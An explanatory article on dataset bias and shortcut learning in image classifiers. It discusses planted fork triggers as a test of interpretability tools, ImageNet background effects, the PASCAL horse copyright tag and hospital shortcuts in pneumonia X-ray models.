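# Dataset bias in image classifiers, and planted triggers as a test of the tools that look for it

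## Image classifiers, dataset bias and planted triggers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "goose" or "ice cream". Classifiers often come to rely on objects that merely accompany a category. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT working on methods for finding faults in neural networks, said that a network trained on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs, will learn to associate forks with food and tennis balls with dogs. Casper and his co-authors had also deliberately built a network that associates forks with cicadas, by changing some of the labels in the training data. He claimed that the altered network and the ordinary one learn their associations for exactly the same reason, which is that the photographs with forks in them tend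 to carry a certain label.

Nobody knows everything an ordinary network has learned. The experimenters know at least one thing the cicada network has learned, so they can test whether someone using a debugging tool finds the fork trigger. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the tool from such a test.

### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Casper and his co-authors used, has about 150,000 of these numbers. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, computes a score for every label, and picks the label with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a widely used network design, the layer just before the scores holds 2,048 numbers. One may be high when the picture contains wires, another when it contains bare ground. To score a label, the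 network multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight for that label and adds up the results. The sum does not separate the object from its surroundings, so if one of the numbers is high when the picture contains forks and has a large positive weight for a food label, a fork anywhere in view raises the score for that food.

During training, the network processes labelled photographs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the whole set. The developers then measure accuracy on photographs that they held back. They usually choose these at random from the same collection, so the held-out photographs resemble the training photographs in every respect, including accidental ones.

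*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of ImageNet that most of this research uses. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each one showed the intended object. Since 2012 the collection has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and each photograph has one label. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only 5 labelling errors.

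But the workers only had to confirm that one object was in the picture, and their instructions encouraged them to accept pictures however cluttered they were. A correctly labelled photograph can therefore also contain a fork, a tablecloth and a person's elbow, none of which the dataset records. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance rather than its context.

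Casper's two examples, which link tennis balls to dogs and forks to food, do not quite fit ImageNet. The dataset has 120 dog breeds but no class called "dog". It does have a "tennis ball" class, so a ball next to a spaniel is both a hint of "spaniel" and the correct object for a competing label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", which is a different link from the one to dogs. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the balls in the ball classes are often too small for a model to detect reliably, and that photographs in the sports classes frequently contain people. Forks avoid the problem of a competing label because ImageNet has no fork class. Casper cited no measurement for either example, and *Red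 Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper the interview was about, gives no figure for the link between forks and food. Both links are plausible, and there is evidence for similar ones, but they should be treated as illustrations rather than findings.

### Bias in the data and shortcuts in the model

A dataset bias is a regularity in how people collected or labelled a dataset that does not hold where the model is used. In the classic treatment, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros complained that some datasets meant to represent the visual world had become closed worlds of their own. A regularity can be true to life and still be a bias in this sense, because whether a dataset is biased depends partly on where people intend to use the model. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen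 and colleagues give the example of cows, which do spend most of their time on grass, but a classifier that relies on the grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. P(label | cue), the probability of the label given that the cue is present, is high in training and different in use. For example, if one training photograph in a thousand has a certain food label, but one in ten of those showing a fork does, then P(label | fork) is 0.1, a hundred times the base rate. Using forks as a cue therefore makes a classifier more accurate on the training data. In a cutlery shop's catalogue, P(label | fork) is roughly zero, but a fork still raises the classifier's score for the food label.

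Published definitions vary in how much of this they include. Both *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, and *DDB* (2025), on image classifiers, state the formal condition as P(label | s) ≠ P(label). This condition alone is too weak because it also holds for cues that belong to the object. An udder, for example, changes the probability of "cow". A link is spurious only if it stops holding, and a definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this requirement. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part holds information about the right answer that the core part lacks, and during deployment it holds none. Under this definition, a fork may add no information when the pasta beside it is plainly visible, but it does when the pasta is blurred or half out of the frame. No definition is generally accepted, and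 *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still lists the lack of a unified formal definition as an open problem.

Most researchers who work with images distinguish core from spurious features only in words. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core if it is always part of the definition of the object, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object without being part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". To apply the distinction, they had five crowd workers look at pictures with a highlighted region and decide whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background, and they took the majority answer. This method works for things one can point to but, as Singla and Feizi acknowledge, it works less well for attributes that have no location, which include some of the best-known cases.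 For example, in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train classifiers of hair colour, most of the blond people are women, so being female becomes a spurious feature for "blond".

A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned and uses, and that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, and they built a simple example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by position. Shape would have separated the two classes in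 the training pictures just as well, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures favoured one rule over another.

Not every model trained on a dataset will exploit a correlation in it, and those that do may exploit it to different degrees. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these degrees using hummingbirds and bird feeders. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%, so it is a correlated feature. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature "spurious" only if the classifier has picked it up, a narrower usage than Singla and Feizi's, and "harmful" if it is enough to produce the label with no hummingbird in the picture. Relying on a correlated feature need not be a fault, since people use context too. Casper's remark about forks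 could mean that a fork slightly raises the score of a food class, or that the model classifies a fork on a bare table as a food.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives an example of the more serious kind of error, in which a model labels a photograph "ski" although it shows only a ski mask and mountains, with no skis. The study attributes to such co-occurrences up to 15% of the errors that state-of-the-art models of the time made on man-made objects. It counted an error as this kind if the wrong label and a correct label for the picture often appear together in ImageNet. This is reasonable evidence that the association misled the model, but removing the ski mask and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test.

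### Trojans and triggers

The cicada network has a trojan, a planted association that makes a model give an unexpected label when a certain feature is present. That feature, here the fork, is called the trigger. Many authors say "backdoor" instead. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers study attackers who slip altered examples into a network's training data. In one early demonstration, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reproduces, a square pattern on a stop sign changes how the network classifies the sign.

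Casper and colleagues repurposed the technique to create planted features, which are features that experimenters deliberately tie to a label so that they know the right answer. For the fork, they relabelled real photographs that already contained one. A trojan made only in this way is called a natural feature trojan. They drew the target class at random from the thousand available, and for the fork it was cicada. A trojan's success rate is the share of validation images containing the trigger to which the model gives the target label. The fork's success rate was 30.8%, so the association is imperfect.

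An image classifier may associate forks with food because of a bias in its training data, or with cicadas because someone planted that trigger. A person told only that a photograph contained a fork would guess food, but never a cicada. Casper thinks this difference matters less than what the two associations have in common. He told Filan that the fork trojan amounts to "simulating a dataset bias", and he expected results on natural feature trojans to be the most relevant to practical debugging, at least where the bug comes from a bias in the data.

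### Three views of the test

Several kinds of tool might help a developer find such associations. A saliency method marks which parts of an image influenced the model's output. Feature synthesis constructs new images or patches that push the model towards a chosen label, so that a person looking at them may recognise the feature responsible, such as a fork. Slice discovery groups a model's errors on a dataset into subsets that share some property, for instance by growing a decision tree over the images until the errors are concentrated in a few branches.

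Casper and colleagues observe that interpretability tools have uncovered previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. Researchers therefore want a way to test these tools, but they disagree about what the test should be. One question is whether helping people recover a trigger that experimenters planted, such as a fork, is good evidence that a tool would help them find a bias that nobody planted.

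Casper and colleagues think planted triggers are a fair test because the answer is known. When a tool run on an ordinary network produces something that looks like a fork, the user cannot tell whether the network really depends on forks or whether they are reading a fork into the output. With a planted trigger, the user can check the output and compare different tools on the same task. Casper and colleagues claim only that this is one way to gain evidence about a tool, and they allow that finding planted triggers may be much easier than real debugging.

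Others would test tools on the biases that datasets already contain. Neuhaus and colleagues come closest to this position. They object that earlier work on spurious features often operates in "toy settings" or needs costly pixel-by-pixel annotation. They search ImageNet itself, then check what they find against real photographs that show the feature without the object. They do not argue against planting triggers, but one objection is that the experimenter chooses what the trigger looks like, how often it occurs and which label it leads to, and any of these choices may make it unlike the biases that cause trouble in practice. Testing on existing biases avoids those choices, but nobody has a complete list of these biases, so a tool is not penalised for missing one that the researchers have also missed.

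A third view is that planted and naturally occurring associations do not differ in kind. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, a trigger is just another feature, and no method can distinguish it from the features already there. In their tennis ball example, the ball works as a trigger although nobody planted it. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) presents a method that searches popular datasets for objects that already appear together. Relabelling the photographs turns those objects into working triggers.

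This doesn't show that a planted fork can stand in for any natural bias. Two associations of the same kind can differ greatly in strength, and a tool may find the strong one and miss the weak one. Khaddaj and colleagues' method for detecting backdoors assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Casper and colleagues cite that work when they warn that trojans tend to be strongly learned. But a planted association can also be fairly weak, as with their own fork, which produces a cicada less than a third of the time.

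## How a classifier comes to rely on a fork or a tennis ball

A classifier can come to rely on a fork even when the food in the photograph would be enough to identify the class. This happens because of how training adjusts the weights, as a model with only two features shows.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must tell photographs of pasta from other photographs. The label y is +1 for pasta and −1 for anything else, and the model receives two numbers for each photograph. The core feature, x_c, represents the look of the food and always equals y. The shortcut feature, x_s, is +3 if there is a fork and −3 if there is none, and its sign matches the label's in 95% of the photographs. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses this task for a shortcut of any size and reliability, because it is about the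 easiest task on which a model could still go wrong.

The model computes a score, w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s, and predicts "pasta" if the score is positive. In logistic regression, training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)). This penalty is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows as the score moves in the wrong direction.

Both weights start at zero, so every photograph has a score of zero and counts equally in the first step. That step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature. The average is 1 for the food and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for the fork, so the weights are now proportional to (1, 2.7). The model is right when y·score is positive, and y·score is now proportional to 1 + 3 × 2.7 = 9.1 when the fork agrees with the label and 1 − 3 × 2.7 = −7.1 when it conflicts. After one step, the model is therefore right on 95% of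 the photographs. It is wrong on every plate of pasta without a fork and every fork without pasta, though a rule that used only the food would have made no mistakes.

If the training set contains no conflicting photographs, y times the features is (1, 3) for every photograph, so every training step moves the weights in that direction and their ratio never changes. The maximum-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that make y·score at least 1 on every training photograph, has the same ratio. It is (0.1, 0.3), since 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. On a conflicting photograph, these weights make y·score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier is still wrong, and more training doesn't help.

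If there are conflicting photographs, the weights must satisfy both w_c + 3w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 3w_s ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which puts no weight on the fork. Training moves the ratio of the fork's weight to the food's toward zero, but slowly, because the steps shrink as the model improves. The calculation is simplest with the penalty e^(−y·score), which behaves much like the logistic one. With this penalty, the fork's weight rises to ln(19)/6, or about 0.49, and stays there, where 19 is the ratio of agreeing to conflicting photographs. The food's weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time. With a step size of 0.1, the model classifies the conflicting photographs correctly after roughly 75 steps. The fork's weight is still a tenth of the food's after about 3,000 steps, and a twentieth after some 420,000.

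This leftover weight does no harm on photographs like those in the training set, but it can cause errors when the cue is unusually prominent or the food is hard to make out. After 3,000 steps, for example, a fork feature larger than 10 would still outweigh the food.

The fork's size matters as much as its reliability. If the fork feature had size 1, the first step would give (1, 0.9), and the model would classify the conflicting photographs correctly from the start. At size 3, a fork that agreed with the label only 56% of the time would outweigh the food after one step. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Size is one of the things that affect availability.

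### Why models use shortcuts they do not need

Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning, and they point to related problems in education and comparative psychology. If they are right, the explanation should not depend much on the details of one kind of network. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

One reason classifiers rely on a shortcut is that it adds information when the object is hard to make out. But they also rely on shortcuts when the core feature is enough to determine the answer. Nagarajan and colleagues trace those cases to two imbalances in the training data, which they call skews.

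The worked example shows statistical skew. Early training steps put weight on the shortcut, and later steps remove its influence very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly still when the shortcut is more reliable. To test this in neural networks, they took a set of images in which an added cue agreed with the label exactly half the time, and duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no distinct images, so a rule that separated the original set still separates the enlarged one. Yet networks trained on the enlarged set depended more on the cue, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

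The geometric skew arises because real objects vary, unlike the identical plates of pasta in the worked example. As a training set grows, it includes more difficult photographs, and a model needs larger weights to separate them all by the core feature alone. The conflicting photographs are few, so small weights are enough to separate them by that feature. The maximum-margin solution minimises the total size of the weights, so it uses the fork for the many agreeing photographs and the food mainly for the conflicting ones.

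Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shortcut's weight. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the conflicting photographs alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs. For a shortcut feature of size 1, the shortcut's weight is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the cue lowers y·score by at least 1.6. A photograph that the model had classified correctly by a margin of 1 would then be misclassified. The proof covers only linear models, and it relies on the observed growth of the weights without explaining it. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for every failure.

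Another explanation is that shortcuts tend to be simpler than the objects they accompany. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that needs one straight cut is simpler than one that needs four. They also built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard network designs, including ResNet-50, learned to classify these images perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles among the images barely changed the networks' scores, but when the digits were shuffled, the scores no longer had any relation to the label. One of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles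 were not too hard to learn.

In these images the two halves never conflicted, so the training data gave no reason to prefer the vehicle. Shah and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on artificial data, in which the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each of the more complex ones allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simplest feature and reached about 95%. When that feature was removed, they reached 100%.

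It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They define it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) still describes the field as having no canonical definition of easy and difficult features. A fork is plausibly simpler than pasta because its outline is fairly constant while pasta comes in many shapes, but this is a guess.

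Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. They generated two hidden features, embedded them in vectors of 100 numbers, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. Networks relied more on the shortcut when it was equally predictive, and even when it was less predictive if it was available enough. An optimal classifier may also make some use of a correlated cue, so they counted only the reliance beyond that. This excess grew with the number of layers.

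They then drew images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, and varied the size of each. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. This may be why backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph, are common shortcuts. The result also suggests that a fork is a less available cue than the tablecloth under it, and a tennis ball less available than the lawn.

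Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that linear networks don't have it and that a common kind of nonlinear network does. This is consistent with the worked example, where the size of the cue decides the result for a linear model, because the example covers the model only after a single step or after training without any conflicting photographs. Hermann and colleagues assessed their models after training on data that did contain conflicts, which gave the linear models a chance to correct for size. The proof is better evidence that nonlinear networks have a bias than of how large it is, since the effect first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure.

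Their last experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water so that most waterbirds appear over water. Networks depended on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at classifying birds in the wrong setting. In practice, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. It also reports that when the data contains several shortcuts, the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another.

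### Large networks and rare exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network larger can increase its dependence on the shortcut, even though a larger network might be expected to have room for both the fork and the food. They divided the CelebA and Waterbirds datasets into groups by label and cue, such as blond men in CelebA, and measured worst-group error, the error on the group where the model did worst. During training they gave extra weight to the small groups so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and passed 60% in networks large enough to fit every training image. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model that fitted the training data perfectly. Average error fell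 as the models grew.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large model can apply the shortcut to the majority and memorise the exceptions, including the blond men, by details that do not recur in new photographs, whereas a small model cannot fit the exceptions one by one, so if they carry enough weight it has to find a rule that covers them. Their simulations fit this account: larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were the same size, and did worse only when the majority was large and the spurious feature carried a clear enough signal.

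With ordinary training, which gives no extra weight to small groups, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error in small and large models alike, so size is not the whole cause. Their result about size mainly explains why giving the exceptions more weight fails to repair a large network. Discarding most of the majority group worked better. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data, with the groups balanced, performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

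### What else the network has learned

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned to recognize the object. The last layer only weighs numbers that the earlier layers have computed, so a network could compute good numbers for the pasta and still give too much weight to the number for the fork. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often the case.

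They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training photographs. Then they tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on plain grey |
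|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any photographs of waterbirds on land or landbirds over water, and it misclassified most of the photographs in its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks.

Kirichenko and colleagues used this to repair networks. They replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small set in which all the groups were the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about four points on both, because the background and the person's gender had been useful on typical images.

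The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, so it may have learned about birds there and not from the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran tests without this earlier training, using two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images. A new last layer could still identify what the lower half of the image showed if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a vehicle. When the digit matched only 99% or 95% of the time, a new last layer identified all three kinds of image well. The complete blindness to vehicles that Shah and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on a cue that always matches the label. Forks accompany food much less regularly, so an ImageNet classifier that uses them has very probably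 learned to recognize the food as well.

Later work supports the finding about features but is less encouraging about the repair. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with methods designed to resist spurious correlations, and found that ordinary training produced highly competitive features. The network's design and earlier training had a large effect on the quality of the features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the repair to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the models susceptible to spurious correlations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the method's success mainly to better group balance in the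 retraining data, and reports limited gains when that data has the same imbalance as the training set. The original method therefore requires someone to know about the fork already, because they have to collect images of forks without food and of food without forks.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Many of these experiments use data built to contain a strong correlation. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) instead measured the effect of backgrounds already in ImageNet. They grouped some of its classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects and produced several altered versions of each image.

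One version replaces the object by repeating a strip of background across the whole picture. Two others put the object on a background from a different photograph, which is of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between these two versions the background gap. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that might confuse a network, but both versions have them, so the gap measures the effect of the background itself. The table shows their results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only to distinguish the nine broad classes.

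| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Guessing would give 11%. Across all the designs tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why ImageNet training reduced the dependence. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more data made no noticeable difference.

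They also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background changed the answer to the background's class. Some backgrounds from insect photographs made a network answer "insect" for as many as 52% of the objects that were not insects. These are worst cases, so the background gap is a better guide to what happens with a random unfamiliar background.

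More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but their accuracy also fell less when the background changed. The networks in this study date from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones. In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues also used ImageNet-9 to test an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a new last layer trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy was 92% when the objects were on black backgrounds and 86% when they were on random ones. Retraining the last layer on images with random backgrounds made the network less dependent on the background. If the retraining set also included some original photographs, accuracy on the originals fell only slightly.

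"Background" in ImageNet-9 includes any other objects in the picture, so a tennis ball next to a dog counts as background, along with the grass. The study has no separate number for the ball. It has no number for forks either, because none of the nine classes is a food. Both of Casper's associations therefore remain illustrative examples.

### When context does harm

A classifier that uses context is not necessarily faulty. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use backgrounds, and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. When they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its predictions barely depended on the background, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

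Kirichenko and colleagues observed that, on Waterbirds, the scores for a whole image are approximately the scores for the bird plus the scores for the background. If food classifiers work in a similar way, a fork adds roughly the same amount to the pasta score wherever it appears. When the pasta is blurred, that amount may produce the right answer. When the pasta is clear and there is no fork, the score is lower, but "pasta" can still be the highest-scoring label. On a bare table, however, the fork may add enough to make "pasta" the highest-scoring label with no food in the picture, which is the case Neuhaus and colleagues call harmful.

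A background gap shows that context influences the answer, but not that context alone can produce it. The background-only images are a closer test of that. The networks trained on ImageNet classified 12% to 21% of them correctly, not far above the 11% expected from guessing, although the same networks had background gaps of 6 to 14 points. Backgrounds seem to have shifted these networks' answers much more often than they determined them. The test may understate the harmful cases, because a repeated strip of background can cut an object such as a ball into pieces or leave it out. For a fork, a more direct test would be to run the classifier on photographs of forks without food and count how often it answers with a food label.

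## Why such biases escape ordinary testing

Developers usually take their test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, so the test set has the same bias. If people nearly always photograph a dish with a fork beside it, the test photographs of that dish contain forks too, and a classifier that relies on the fork classifies them correctly.

The few test photographs that lack the fork barely affect the score. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class. If one photograph of the dish has no fork and the classifier gets it wrong, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points on that class but by only 0.002 points over all 50,000 photographs. For a classifier that is right about three quarters of the time, random variation in which photographs were chosen for the set changes overall accuracy by about 0.2 points, a hundred times as much. Checking each class separately may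 not help. If 2% of photographs of the dish lack a fork, there is a 36% chance that a random 50 include none of them.

The biased classifier may even score higher. Suppose classifier A recognises the dish 90% of the time when there is a fork and 40% of the time without one, while classifier B ignores forks and is right 85% of the time. If 95% of the test photographs show a fork, A scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5%, and a developer would choose it over B. Where only 10% of photographs show a fork, A's accuracy is 45% and B's is still 85%.

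The fork trojan that Casper and colleagues planted would also be hard to notice from a test score. They created it by relabelling photographs of forks as cicadas, about one in every 1,500 training photographs. If forks are equally common in the validation set, about 33 of its photographs contain one. At the trojan's success rate of 30.8%, the network would misclassify about ten of these as cicadas, which would lower accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

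Held-out tests are good at catching overfitting, in which a model fits its training photographs so closely that it does badly on new ones. But they can miss a shortcut, because it also works on new photographs from the same source. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, showed how little of a picture a network may need. In each small CIFAR-10 photograph, they kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a trained network and masked the rest. People could not make out the objects, but new networks trained only on these remnants lost little accuracy on remnants of test pictures. The choice of pixels may itself have carried some information about the label, since the network that chose them was given the whole picture.

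Carter and colleagues also found that networks differ in the pixels they need. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same design and training data reached only 25.8% on the same remnants. Networks can evidently learn many different rules from the dataset, and a test score doesn't show which one a network has learned.

### Testing on someone else's photographs

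Testing a classifier on a dataset that other people collected can expose a bias. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets, including ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained each classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, then tested it on all six datasets. They measured average precision, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The mean score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

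Some datasets are harder than others, so a drop isn't always a sign of bias. In the same study, a classifier trained to find people in ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on its own, because two of the others were very easy. Even the large drop for cars doesn't show which features the classifiers relied on.

Another of their experiments is more like the fork problem. A car detector has to locate the cars in a picture. It learns partly from examples of things that are not cars, and a dataset can contain only a small sample of those. Torralba and Efros tested each detector on cars from its own dataset, but took the examples without cars from all six datasets. Average precision fell by 16% to 20% for three of the datasets, which suggests that those detectors were mistaking unfamiliar things for cars. The detectors' original test sets had too few unfamiliar things to show the problem.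 The ImageNet detector's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's examples without cars.

They also asked how to make sure that a boat classifier relies on the boat when every photograph of a boat also shows water. They proposed adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. The equivalent for the fork would be photographs of forks without food. If a dataset has no such photographs, testing on it will not reveal that a classifier labels every lone fork as pasta.

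### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known case of this kind comes from PASCAL VOC. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the 2007 version, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to statistics computed on small patches of a photograph. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was 80.45% and 81.60% respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

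Lapuschkin and colleagues then applied a saliency method that divides a classifier's score among a picture's pixels. The network's score for "horse" came mostly from the horse and rider, while the older classifier's came mostly from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When they erased the tag from a photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse.

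The PASCAL VOC photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for many years. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag predicted horses there too. Testing on untagged horses could have revealed a problem, but finding its cause required examining individual decisions. The edited pictures then confirmed the cause, which the saliency maps alone could not do.

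Besides the tag, the older classifier also used the hurdles in the many horse photographs that came from show-jumping events. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a different kind of model, trained to pick out horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures, also responded to the tags and the bars. The boat classifier relied on water at the bottom of the picture, the fault that Torralba and Efros had worried about. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane" when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it.

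The neural network had a less obvious fault. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue band, which the network learned to use as a cue. The researchers had inspected saliency maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity and revealed an unexpected group among the aeroplanes. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

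### The hospitals in the X-rays

In the medical case, the shortcut was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network of hospitals. They trained a classifier on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

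The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai training data and 1.2% in the NIH data. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai one above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so much of its overall AUC of 0.931 must have come from telling the two hospitals apart.

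Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

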